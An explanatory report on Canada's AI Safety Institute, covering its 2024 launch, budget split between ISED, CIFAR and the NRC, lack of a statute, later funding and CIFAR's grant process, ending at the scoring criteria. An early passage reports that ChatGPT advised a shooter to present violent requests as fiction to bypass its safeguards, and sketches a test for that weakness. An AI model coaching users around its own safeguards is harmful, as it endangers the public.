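# The Canadian AI Safety Institute and how it funds research

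## What an AI safety institute is and how Canada came to have one

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) is a federal body that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, largely by funding researchers outside government. The Government of Canada launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. An office in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal innovation department, leads it. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that awards research funding, runs its grants. The National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the federal research agency, carries out the projects that the government directs.

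Several other governments have similar institutes. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has the same initials as the Canadian institute (CAISI).

### What such an institute does

An AI safety institute tests AI models, does or funds research on their risks, writes guidance for the people who build and use them, and works with its counterparts abroad. The mix varies by country. The UK and the US set up their institutes partly to test models that developers hand over voluntarily, as Hemmadi reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024). The Canadian AI Safety Institute lists all four kinds of work on its site but puts research first. Its guidance includes a July 2026 post on what evaluators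 should disclose when they publish results.

Most of this work concerns frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in November 2023 but no longer is. Institutes therefore have to keep learning how to test each new generation of models.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards may fail, for example, when a user presents a harmful request as fiction. After a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards this way when asking about violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). An evaluator could test for this weakness by giving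 a chatbot the same few hundred requests twice, once plainly and once as fiction, and comparing how often it refuses.

Anyone with an account can run a test like that on a public chatbot. Testing a model before its release requires the developer's permission, known as pre-deployment access. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, eight large developers agreed to let the UK institute check their products before launch. A year later, Hemmadi reported that the institute had had trouble getting access to those systems. The agreement was voluntary, so developers could delay access or change their minds.

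State capacity is a government's ability to carry out a task it has set itself, which here means finding out what AI models can do and acting on the answer. Late in 2026 an apparent attack on federal systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents in an online export control system. Days afterwards Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, told reporters that attackers were using AI to find existing vulnerabilities. He gave no details of this attack, and it is not public whether AI played any part in it. *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports his remarks and the C$2 million he announced for CAISI to research cyber defence. A government with state capacity in this field could use the newest models to look for flaws in a copy of its own systems and repair them before attackers find them. Otherwise it has to take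 the word of the developer, or of an ally that has run the tests.

### From the 2017 strategy to the launch

Canada had a system for funding AI research long before it had a policy on AI safety. In 2017 it became the first country with a national AI strategy. The government put C$125 million into the first phase and gave CIFAR the lead (Government of Canada, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). CIFAR's task was to attract, train and keep leading researchers, chiefly through the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which support scientists at Canadian universities. The strategy also designated three centres as national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Amii and Mila had grown out of existing university research groups, while Vector was new.

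The second phase, which runs from 2021 to 2031, began with C$443.8 million from the 2021 budget. Of that, C$208 million over ten years went to CIFAR's work on talent and research. Each national AI institute could receive up to C$20 million over five years to help businesses turn research into products. None of these budget lines was for safety, but they meant that when safety reached the political agenda, Ottawa already had a charity used to handling its AI research money and three institutes whose researchers could apply for it.

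The British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Canada signed the resulting declaration, along with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States and China. The UK government (2023) described the declaration as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories said that developers of the most powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and named testing and evaluation among the ways to meet it.

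At the summit, Canada also joined a smaller group of ten governments, the European Union and ten companies that recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. The UK government's (2023) list of the group's members includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI, but no Canadian company. François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, told the news outlet The Logic at the summit that he was interested in a Canadian institute.

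The money came five months later. On 7 April 2024 the Prime Minister of Canada (2024), Justin Trudeau, announced a C$2.4 billion AI package from the coming federal budget:

| Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Computing power and infrastructure | C$2 billion |
| AI start-ups and adoption in critical sectors | C$200 million |
| Help for small and medium-sized businesses | C$100 million |
| Skills training for workers whom AI may affect | C$50 million |
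| A Canadian AI safety institute | C$50 million |
| An office to enforce a proposed AI law | C$5.1 million |

The institute's share of the package was about 2 per cent. The package was industrial with a safety component, and officials continued to describe the institute in industrial terms. When Champagne launched CAISI in Montréal on 12 November 2024, he argued that people need to feel AI is safe before they will use it, and that wider use would raise productivity. A week later, the new institutes from around the world held their first joint meeting, in San Francisco.

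### The mandate

The Canadian AI Safety Institute says it aims to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can "understand and act on the risks" of advanced AI. It names two groups of risks: those from synthetic content, including impersonation and fraud, and those from developing or deploying "systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight".

Police already see fraud with cloned voices, and researchers can study it with tools that anyone can buy. A system that hinders human oversight is one that people cannot reliably monitor, correct or switch off, and that worry is mostly about the most capable models and their successors. At the launch, Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that bias and AI-generated disinformation needed urgent work, and added that the institute "can't ignore" the existential risks AI may pose.

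The mandate gives CAISI no say over whether a developer may release a model. On launch day, a senior official told Hemmadi that the mandate included testing, but that the federal government had not yet decided which risks to test for or whether to seek access to systems before their release.

### Why Canada might prefer to fund research

The official reason for the design is to draw on Canada's "world-leading AI research ecosystem and talent base", according to *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024). According to the same release, Canada has 10 per cent of the world's top-tier AI researchers, the second most of any country, and has produced more AI papers per head than any other G7 member since 2019. Stephen Toope, the president of CIFAR, also spoke of drawing on the strengths of Canada's scientific community. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing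 Award winner who founded Mila, called substantial investment in safety research essential because frontier models were developing so fast. In CIFAR's announcement, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), the heads of all three national AI institutes make much the same case.

Neither release explains why Canada did not build a large testing body instead. What follows is inference.

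The simplest explanation for running the research through CIFAR is convenience. CIFAR had managed federal AI money for seven years, so a research programme could start without a new agency. That programme received C$27 million of the C$50 million. An average of C$10 million a year also pays for more research as grants to scientists whom universities already employ than as salaries and computing for a new government laboratory.

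Geography probably mattered too. Most frontier developers are American, and a government has little power over companies based elsewhere. If Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, struggled to get models before launch, Canada could expect to do no better. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of June 2026, the government does say that the country is home to "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world". That presumably means Cohere, a Toronto firm. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Ottawa has since announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere. A national testing body would still have only one domestic frontier developer to test, and the state would hold a stake in it. Geography explains why Canada might not get models before their release, but not why it would do little testing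 of models already on the market, which needs no developer's permission.

A third possibility is a division of labour among allies. Developers have pressed governments to share testing so that companies need not submit the same model to every institute. Melika Carroll, who runs government affairs at Cohere, told Hemmadi that governments could cut duplication by recognising each other's assessments. A middle-sized country could then supply science and rely on others for tests. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes the relationship in roughly this way, pairing Canadian strength in research with British expertise in testing and evaluation. But this is a British description from two years after the launch, so it is weak evidence of what Canadian ministers had in mind in 2024.

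The preference for funding research outside government has lasted. When asked in September 2026 whether Canada was taking a leading role on AI safety, Solomon pointed to C$150 million for Bengio's effort to build safer AI, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. That is three times CAISI's original budget, and it pays for outside research. But in its June 2026 strategy, the government also promised C$50 million to expand CAISI itself, partly so that it can evaluate models.

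### No statute behind it

The government originally planned for CAISI to provide expertise alongside a regulator. In June 2022 it had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. The Act would have regulated AI in the private sector, especially the systems with the greatest effect on health, safety and human rights. An AI and Data Commissioner would have enforced it, and the 2024 package included C$5.1 million for the commissioner's office. When CAISI launched, the government still named the Act as one of the institute's companion measures, although the bill had stalled in a parliamentary committee.

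The bill died eight weeks later, on 6 January 2025, when the Governor General accepted Trudeau's request to prorogue Parliament. Prorogation ends a session and kills every bill that has not yet passed. Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* explains that such a bill can return only if someone reintroduces it and it goes through three readings in each house again. Other rules remained, though none is a general federal law on AI. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* points to provincial legislation such as Ontario's Bill 194, federal Treasury Board instruments and sector regulators.

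A newer bill, C-34, would place a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind social media platforms and AI chatbots, and a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on it in November 2026, as CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reported. The duties described in press accounts concern harmful content and help for users in crisis, and would not obviously oblige a developer to let CAISI examine a new model's capabilities. For now, the institute can do so only if the developer agrees.

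Canada aims to understand and act on the risks of frontier AI, and has allocated more than half of its institute's original budget to a research charity outside government. Can a state that mostly funds outside research gain the ability to judge frontier AI for itself?

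## The budget and the three bodies that share the work

The government set aside C$50 million for CAISI's first five years. ISED has disclosed that C$27 million of it, or 54 per cent, goes to CIFAR under a contribution agreement that runs from 8 November 2024, four days before the institute's launch, to 31 March 2029. The remaining C$23 million, an average of C$4.6 million a year, is for the office inside ISED and the work of the NRC.

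The split of the C$23 million between the office and the NRC does not appear to be public. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024) and ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025) brief its minister for questions about CAISI in the House of Commons. Both give the C$50 million total and describe the three bodies, but neither includes a sum for the office or the NRC, staff numbers, or the name of anyone in charge.

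| Body | Its part of the work | What ties it to CAISI | Money disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISED office | Policy coordination and international work | It is part of the department | No separate figure |
| CIFAR | Investigator-led research | Contribution agreement | C$27 million to March 2029 |
| NRC | Government-directed projects | Memorandum of understanding | No separate figure |

If a specialist cost C$200,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space, C$4.6 million would pay for 23 specialists across the office and the NRC, with nothing left for computing or travel. The real number could be higher if the NRC uses scientists it already pays from its own budget.

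According to the 2025 note, CAISI also signed a C$1 million partnership with the UK AI Security Institute in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. ISED does not say which part of the C$50 million covers it.

### The CIFAR money year by year

Each year ISED sends Parliament a spending plan. ISED's *2025–26 Departmental Plan* shows no forecast payment for the CIFAR stream in 2024–25 and planned payments of C$6 million in each of the next three years. (The federal financial year runs from April to March.) Those three payments come to C$18 million, which leaves C$9 million of the C$27 million for 2028–29. Either the last payment is 50% larger than the others, or ISED has changed the yearly amounts since it wrote the plan.

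Parliament has to approve each year's payment of CIFAR's C$27 million in safety funding when it votes on the estimates, the government's annual request for permission to spend. CIFAR's funding from the first phase of the national AI strategy was more secure, because Parliament had authorised it in a statute and did not have to vote on it again every year. CIFAR does not have to repay the safety funding if it spends the money as agreed.

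Safety is also a fairly small part of CIFAR's work for the federal government. ISED planned to give CIFAR C$11.6 million in 2025–26 for its core activities, which cover many fields besides AI. Federal accounts in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Section 18* show another C$22.7 million paid to CIFAR for the national AI strategy in 2024–25. In May 2026 the government announced C$24 million for 20 new AI research chairs and 22 renewals, according to BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent*. That is nearly as much as the funding for CIFAR's whole safety programme.

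The national AI institutes also have their own federal funding. Besides the sums from the 2021 budget, the Government of Canada gave them C$24 million over three years from 2025–26 to turn research into commercial applications. Their researchers can use CAISI's money to work on safety, but CAISI does not fund the institutes' operations.

### The office inside ISED

At the launch, the Government of Canada gave the office the tasks of overseeing the research agenda and engaging with international partners. The briefing note that ISED prepared two weeks later replaced the first task with "policy coordination". Overseeing a research agenda requires staff who can tell a good safety project from a poor one, while coordinating policy requires staff who can brief ministers and get several departments to agree. The office probably does some of both, but outsiders can't tell in what proportion without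 a staff list.

CAISI and Australia co-lead the international network's research on synthetic content, and CAISI hosted the network's third in-person meeting in Vancouver. Canada renewed its partnership with the UK in October 2026, during Solomon's visit to London (ISED, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

The best public evidence of the office's size gives only a very loose upper limit. ISED's *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada’s 2026-27 Departmental Plan* (2026) lists CAISI under science, technology, research and commercialisation, for which the department planned 137 full-time staff in all. If ISED counts the office's staff there, the office has fewer than 137 people, and presumably far fewer, since the same heading covers university laboratories, genomics and research security. The department also expects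 to cut about 614 posts by 2028–29, roughly a tenth of the 5,908 it planned for 2026–27. It is unclear whether any of those posts are in CAISI's office.

On its web page for the institute, ISED mentions "in-house expertise" but names no director and gives only a shared mailbox as a contact. Elissa Strome, who commented on CAISI at its launch, is not the director, since she was still at CIFAR in May 2026, according to BetaKit.

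The lack of a publicly named head matters more at CAISI than it would in an ordinary policy branch. A developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model, or a foreign institute deciding whether to share a test result, will want to know who is responsible for keeping it confidential. CAISI may well give them a name in private, but Parliament and the public can only ask the minister.

### What ISED can direct at CIFAR

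Parliament approves the year's spending, ISED pays CIFAR under the agreement, and CIFAR selects projects, which researchers carry out mostly at universities. ISED has the most control when it writes the agreement and less at each later step.

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls federal spending, sets the general rules for these payments and distinguishes contributions from grants and purchases. When a department buys something, it receives a product or service. With a grant, it pays someone who meets set criteria and normally does not ask how they spent the money. With a contribution, the department receives no product or service for itself, but it attaches conditions, and the recipient must account for the money and accept audits.

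ISED can set the purpose of the CIFAR money, the costs it may cover, and the results and reports it expects from CIFAR. It can withhold a payment if CIFAR breaks the conditions, but it cannot use the agreement to commission specific work. If a new model came out in March and the minister wanted to know by May whether it could help someone break into a power grid, ISED could hire a company to find out or ask the NRC. It could not properly tell CIFAR to have a grant-holder drop her own project and run the test.

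In this investigator-led stream, researchers propose the questions and CIFAR makes the awards, so ISED does not ordinarily choose the projects. The department can still have influence, since it agrees on broad themes with CIFAR and, according to its 2025–26 plan, meets CIFAR regularly to discuss progress. The public entry for the agreement is a summary without clauses on selection, so it does not show whether ISED can veto projects or take part in choosing them.

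The summary does list what ISED expects in return for the C$27 million:

- better scientific knowledge, skills and infrastructure
- collaboration among universities, companies and public bodies
- AI safety knowledge that Canadian policymakers can use
- trained people who stay in the field
- research that contributes to "knowledge transfer"

Only the third item is plainly about government. A project could satisfy most of the list by training two doctoral students, bringing two universities together and producing a widely cited paper, even if no official read the paper. The department's measures have the same weakness. ISED places the CIFAR stream under a departmental result on knowledge transfer. Its 2026–27 plan tracks that result by how often other scientists cite Canadian research and how much university research is paid for by businesses. Both could rise even if the government still could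 not test AI models.

On paper, the reporting requirements for the safety stream look lighter than those for CIFAR's older funding. For the core money, ISED requires quarterly financial reports and annual reporting, and it publishes eight performance indicators, such as the number of publications and partnerships. The entry for the safety stream mentions regular meetings but lists no indicators. ISED also gives no date for an evaluation, saying that the programme is new and will be monitored as required. CIFAR must still account for the money, as with every contribution, but the plan includes no public measure that a member of Parliament could use in 2029 to decide whether the C$27 million was well spent.

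Because ISED is not buying the research, the researchers and their universities keep their data, code and papers unless the agreement says otherwise. ISED sees what they publish and what CIFAR reports. An agreement can give the government a licence to use the results, but the summary doesn't mention one. Officials can download a published benchmark like anyone else, but the government would need some arrangement to get a test that researchers would rather not publish, such as a set of prompts that reliably gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot.

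If a contribution goes badly, the department's last resort is to move the work elsewhere. ISED did this recently with Sustainable Development Technology Canada, an arm's-length foundation that selected and funded clean technology projects with federal money under contribution agreements. After the Auditor General reported on the foundation in June 2024, the government announced that it would transfer the programme to the NRC to improve accountability, transparency and integrity. ISED kept paying the foundation only so that it could wind itself up. The case is not evidence against CIFAR, but it gives an idea of how drastic the department's last resort is, and it suggests that the government already sees the NRC as the place for work it wants to control more closely.

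### The memorandum with the NRC

ISED and the NRC work together under a memorandum of understanding, which sets out in writing who does what. Courts would not normally enforce such a memorandum between two federal bodies, because both belong to the same government. If the NRC fell behind, ISED would raise the delay with the NRC's management or its minister.

In practice, this looser document probably gives ISED more control than the contract with CIFAR does. The government directs the projects from the start, and at the launch it gave cybersecurity and joint work with other AI safety institutes as examples. Because federal employees lead the projects, ISED can ask for a particular test, receive the result before publication, or keep it confidential. If the minister wanted the power-grid question answered by May, ISED would go to the NRC, assuming the NRC had people and computers free.

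The different legal forms may also explain why the C$27 million is public and the NRC's share is not. Federal departments disclose their grants and contributions to outside recipients in a searchable database, which lists the C$27 million. Money that moves from one federal body to another is neither a grant nor a contribution, so the NRC's share would not appear there. This makes Canada's own ability to test AI harder to judge, because the best-documented part of the budget is the money that leaves the government.

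In its 2026–27 plan, published before the new national strategy, ISED gave one sign of growth: CAISI would build capacity for an "AI Safety Assurance laboratory" at the NRC. The passage gives no cost, number of staff or opening date, so the laboratory is only an intention for now. It would matter because a permanent laboratory can keep tools and experienced people together after individual projects end.

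### An office without a statute

CAISI has no founding law and is not a separate legal body, so ISED signs its agreements. For example, the AI safety agreement with Australia listed on CAISI's web page is between the two countries' industry departments (ISED's legal name is the Department of Industry).

Because CAISI is part of a department, the government could launch it in 2024 without passing a bill, seven months after Trudeau announced the money. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which did have to pass Parliament, died in committee. Being part of a department also makes CAISI easy to adapt. Responsibility for it passed from Champagne, the innovation minister, to Solomon, the first minister for AI, without any change in the law.

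The same flexibility makes the institute fragile. Without repealing any law, a later government could rename the office, merge it with another branch or let it lapse when the first C$50 million runs out. CAISI has no board of its own and no legal guarantee that it may publish findings that embarrass the minister. Such a guarantee could become important because the minister responsible for CAISI also promotes Canadian AI companies, and the state has invested in the most prominent of them.

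Parliament does not get a separate CAISI budget to examine. The institute is covered in a few sentences of the 2026–27 plan of a department that expected to spend C$8.8 billion that year. CAISI's original funding averaged C$10 million a year, or about 0.1 per cent of that amount.

A statute could give CAISI a stable budget, a duty to publish and, if Parliament chose, the power to obtain information from developers. Only that power would change what the institute can find out about a model its developer does not want to share. The NRC has a statute, but it has no more right than CAISI to demand a model from OpenAI.

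### Another C$50 million in 2026

In *AI for All*, its national AI strategy of June 2026, the Government of Canada promised C$50 million to expand CAISI's ability to track emerging risks, advance technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". The strategy does not define a transparent evaluation. The term most naturally means that CAISI would publish its methods and results, which would let outsiders check them, though it would have to withhold details that could help an attacker.

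The CAISI pledge appears to be new money, although it matches the original budget and could conceivably be the same money announced twice. The strategy refers to expanding the institute, and it often says when funding was announced earlier. For example, it attributes C$1.75 billion for venture capital, C$159 million for intellectual property programmes and C$50 million for a job-matching service to Budget 2025, but it does not attribute the CAISI pledge to any earlier announcement.

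Press reports also suggest that the money is new, though they are limited evidence. *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026), from the technology site iPhone in Canada, gives the site's own tally of the strategy, which excludes money Ottawa had already announced and counts CAISI's C$50 million as new spending. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) puts the strategy's total lower, at C$2.3 billion, and also lists C$50 million for the institute. The money is probably new, which would bring CAISI's total to C$100 million, but neither the strategy nor the launch release from the Prime Minister of Canada confirms that figure.

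The spending period is just as uncertain. The release describes the strategy as a programme for the next five years but gives no schedule for CAISI. Over five years, C$50 million would add C$10 million a year, doubling the institute's original average. If the government spends the money by March 2029, when the CIFAR agreement ends, the increase would be about C$17 million a year over three financial years.

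The government has not said which body will get the money, and that choice may matter more than the total. CIFAR could fund the technical research, while the ISED office could track risks. Evaluations for the government's own use fit poorly under a contribution agreement, for the reasons above, but would suit the planned NRC laboratory. If all of the new money stayed with the office and the NRC, funding for work inside government would more than triple, from C$23 million to C$73 million. If ISED divided the new money as it divided the first C$50 million, that funding would double to C$46 million, and CIFAR would again receive the larger share.

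Even on the generous assumption, the pledge is only about 2 per cent of the C$2.3 billion that Swensrude reports for the strategy. The national AI institutes are to get C$130 million for commercialisation, more than two and a half times the size of the pledge.

### The cyber-defence money

On 3 December 2026, days after the apparent attack on federal systems came to light, Solomon announced C$2 million for CAISI to research cyber defence. Karadeglija reported that Solomon said the research would aim to develop new defences, understand attacks that use AI, make AI agents more secure, and detect threats earlier. An AI agent carries out tasks with some independence, such as browsing the web or running code, and an attacker who takes control of one can misuse whatever access it has.

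The report describes the sum as money the government is giving to the institute, but does not specify whether it is part of the C$50 million promised in June or additional to it. It also does not state the period the money covers or which body will administer it. The NRC looks like the natural choice, since the government named cybersecurity as an example of the NRC's stream at the launch, but CIFAR could also run a call for proposals with this amount.

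C$2 million is not much for four aims. At the assumed C$200,000 a person, it would pay for ten specialists for one year, or two or three for each aim. They could produce a useful tool or a few good studies, but defending federal networks is a job for agencies such as the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence and cyber agency. Reporters asked Solomon whether government cyber defence and that agency also needed more money. He did not answer directly and suggested that the prime minister might have more to announce.

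### The larger sum for LawZero

Ottawa's largest commitment to AI safety bypasses CAISI. On 16 September 2026, Solomon announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montréal in 2025, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Solomon later put Canada's investment at C$150 million, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026).

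LawZero wants to build what it calls Scientist AI, a system that would monitor AI agents and stop them from doing harm. BetaKit reported that the money will pay for a larger international research team, a new office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Neither account of the announcement specifies the funding's duration or legal form, or mentions a role for CAISI.

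| Commitment | Announced | Amount | Period | Who spends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR programme | 2024 | C$27 million | To March 2029 | CIFAR and the researchers it funds |
| ISED office and NRC | 2024 | C$23 million | Five years | ISED and the NRC, in unknown shares |
| CAISI expansion | June 2026 | C$50 million | Not stated | Not stated |
| LawZero, Canada's share | September 2026 | About C$150 million | Not stated | LawZero |
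| Cyber-defence research | December 2026 | C$2 million | Not stated | CAISI, through an unnamed body |

If the June money is new and LawZero receives the full amount, these commitments add up to C$252 million. About 70 per cent of that goes to LawZero and CIFAR, both outside government. The C$23 million for the ISED office and the NRC is about 9 per cent. The remaining 21 per cent has no confirmed recipient, so at most 30 per cent could stay inside government.

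The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ottawa. LawZero is trying to build a new kind of AI, which takes a great deal of computing power, while an evaluator can learn a lot by testing models that somebody else paid to train. A government could sensibly spend more on building such a system than on testing existing ones. A German partner is also contributing to LawZero, and there is no sign that Canada could have attracted a similar contribution to its own testing staff.

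The funding also has an industrial purpose. In its strategy, the Government of Canada put CAISI in the part about protecting Canadians, but put LawZero beside Cohere in the part about building up Canadian AI champions. It wrote that safe-by-design research could lead the world if "scaled commercially". Solomon also described the funding as a way to strengthen the country's sovereign AI capacity. Some of the C$150 million therefore competes as much with subsidies for data centres and start-ups as with money for model evaluations.

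Still, the sums show that Ottawa is most willing to pay for the development of safer AI by scientists it does not direct. BetaKit reports that LawZero chose a non-profit structure partly to insulate itself from government pressure. That independence may be good for the research, but it also means that officials cannot call on LawZero's staff when they need a model tested. Before public bodies could rely on Scientist AI, someone other than LawZero would have to check that it catches the behaviour it is meant to catch. Canada would need its own evaluators or have to borrow another country's.

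## How CIFAR chooses, funds and checks safety research

By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced 24 safety projects worth about C$4.4 million, roughly a sixth of the C$27 million that ISED has agreed to pay it by March 2029. The largest awards were C$700,000, and the smallest were at most C$70,000 a year. A council drawn mostly from the three national AI institutes helped choose the winners.

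### Who steers the programme

Two co-directors lead the scientific side of the CIFAR programme. Nicolas Papernot is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. Catherine Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila who studies how to regulate AI, especially in health care. Both already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs when CIFAR appointed them in December 2024.

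The Co-Directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, chair the CAISI Research Council. The Council was to meet every month from January 2025 to "set priorities and make funding decisions", according to Brooks (2024), in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*. In a recruitment notice from the same weeks, CIFAR described a more limited role for the Council, which was to give CIFAR advice and guidance. These descriptions could both be true if the Council decides in practice who gets funded, while CIFAR, which signed the agreement with ISED, formally makes the awards and is accountable for the money.

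Membership is part-time work. CIFAR offered a small annual honorarium and held the meetings on Zoom. It opened three seats to anyone active in Canadian AI who sent in a CV and a statement of up to 250 words. The full list appeared in February 2025, in Brooks (2025), in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*:

| Main link | Members |
| --- | --- |
| Vector Institute | Nicolas Papernot (co-director), Sheila McIlraith, Deval Pandya |
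| Mila | Catherine Régis (co-director), Benjamin Prud'homme, Reihaneh Rabbany |
| Amii | Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, Geoffrey Rockwell |
| University of British Columbia | Mathias Lécuyer |
| CIFAR | Elissa Strome |
| NRC | Joel Martin |

Eight of the eleven members belong to institutes whose researchers compete for the grants. Martin, the NRC's chief digital research officer, is the only member from a federal body. His membership at least lets the NRC see what CIFAR is funding. No member works for ISED, for an AI developer or for a civil society group.

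Four months after the list appeared, McIlraith was among the winners of the first ten grants. Nothing suggests that she helped judge her own proposal. CIFAR's announcements of the Council and the grants mention no conflict-of-interest rule, and neither does its second call for proposals, which describes the review in some detail. CIFAR may well have such a rule, since research funders normally ask members with a stake in an application to leave the discussion.

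Conflicts of this kind are hard to avoid in a small field. Each of the first ten winning teams included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, so CIFAR was already supporting someone on every team. If CIFAR barred Council members from applying, it would lose either good applicants or good reviewers. A less disruptive remedy would be to publish, with each round of awards, which members had stepped aside from which decisions.

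At a CIFAR webinar in February 2025, the co-directors said the programme would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, loss of privacy and bias (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). They initially put less weight on the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten human survival, and they left out AI's environmental effects to save money for safety. They chose topics using the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, who also won one of the first ten grants. The programme has since moved somewhat towards the longer-term risks, mainly by joining a British-led fund for alignment research.

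### Four kinds of award

| Award | Announced | Projects | Sum for each | Term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catalyst Projects, first call | 4 June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 | One year |
| Solution Networks | 19 November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 | Two years |
| Alignment Project | 19 February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 | One year, with a possible second |
| Catalyst Projects, second call | 28 March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$140,000 | Up to two years |

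Catalyst Projects are small grants for new ideas. According to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025), each grant in the first round could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, who have finished a doctorate but usually do not yet have a permanent post. CIFAR calls them AI Safety Postdoctoral Fellows and wants them to form a community of young researchers in the field. The first round had room for 20 fellows.

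Fellows seem to enter the scheme through a professor's grant, without a separate national competition. In the second call, CIFAR offered to help winners recruit fellows and said it would invite those fellows to join the community. Winners could use the grant to pay fellows' salaries. If first-round winners could do so too, two fellows at C$50,000 each would have used up a C$100,000 grant and left nothing for computing or travel, so many teams could probably afford only one. A one-year grant also means a short contract for someone starting a career, since a fellow hired in September would be applying for the next job by spring.

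Solution Networks are larger teams that build something for people outside universities. The first is developing tools to help courts spot AI-generated evidence, and the second deals with bias against speakers of Nigerian Pidgin. Each receives C$700,000 over two years, according to *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025). The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a federal corporation that supports research in developing countries, is paying an undisclosed share of the Pidgin project's cost.

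CIFAR also runs Solution Networks outside the safety programme, and its standard terms for them suggest how the safety networks' money is divided. Under those terms, a co-director receives C$60,000 a year and each other core member C$25,000. Each safety network has two co-directors and four other members, so these payments would take C$220,000 of its C$350,000 a year, leaving C$130,000 for building the tool, meetings and other expenses. The safety networks may have different terms, since their total funding is higher than the standard formula would give for two years.

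The Alignment Project is an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. When Canada joined in July 2025, the fund totalled £15.9 million, or about C$29 million, according to the Government of Canada (2025). Canada contributed C$1 million, about 3 per cent of the total. CAISI made this contribution through CIFAR, so the money probably comes out of CIFAR's C$27 million. The other backers include the British research funder ARIA, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

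Canada's fairly small payment into the fund was reserved for Canadian research, but it gave Canadian researchers access to more than cash. Davidson reported in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (2025) that the fund offered up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits across all its projects, and help from the British institute's alignment and control teams. Applicants anywhere could ask for up to £1 million, but the four Canadian projects received C$165,000 each, less than a tenth of that. Applications went to the British institute, and it is unclear how it and CIFAR divided the choice of Canadian winners.

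Renewals could be a problem because Canada's C$1 million would cover a second year for only two of the four projects. One year of funding for all four costs C$660,000, and a second year would bring the total to C$1.32 million. Even if all four went well, CIFAR would have to find another C$320,000 itself, get it from a partner, or let some of the projects end.

### One call from start to finish

CIFAR opened its second Catalyst call on 3 October 2025. It sought sociotechnical research, which studies how AI systems and the people and institutions around them affect one another. The full terms are in CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*.

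One or two principal investigators could lead a project. Each needed a faculty post at a Canadian university, so independent researchers, companies and charity staff could collaborate on a project but not lead it. The main investigator had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities, such as law, economics, history or philosophy. CIFAR strongly encouraged applicants to work with computer scientists and offered to introduce them.

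Suggested questions ranged from how public opinion affects the adoption of AI to what regulators can learn from nuclear power and aviation. CIFAR welcomed other topics but asked every team to explain how its project fitted CAISI's priority areas. Because ISED influences the programme's themes, this requirement gives it indirect influence over individual applicants.

A proposal could run to seven pages, not counting references. It had to include the method, a timetable, expected results, the likely effect on society and, where relevant, a plan for getting computing power. Applicants also submitted a detailed budget, CVs and up to half a page on the team's expertise. They could ask for up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years. The deadline was 14 November.

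The Research Council and external experts then scored the proposals:

| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Potential societal impact | 35% |
| Originality and significance | 25% |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% |
| Feasibility | 15% |
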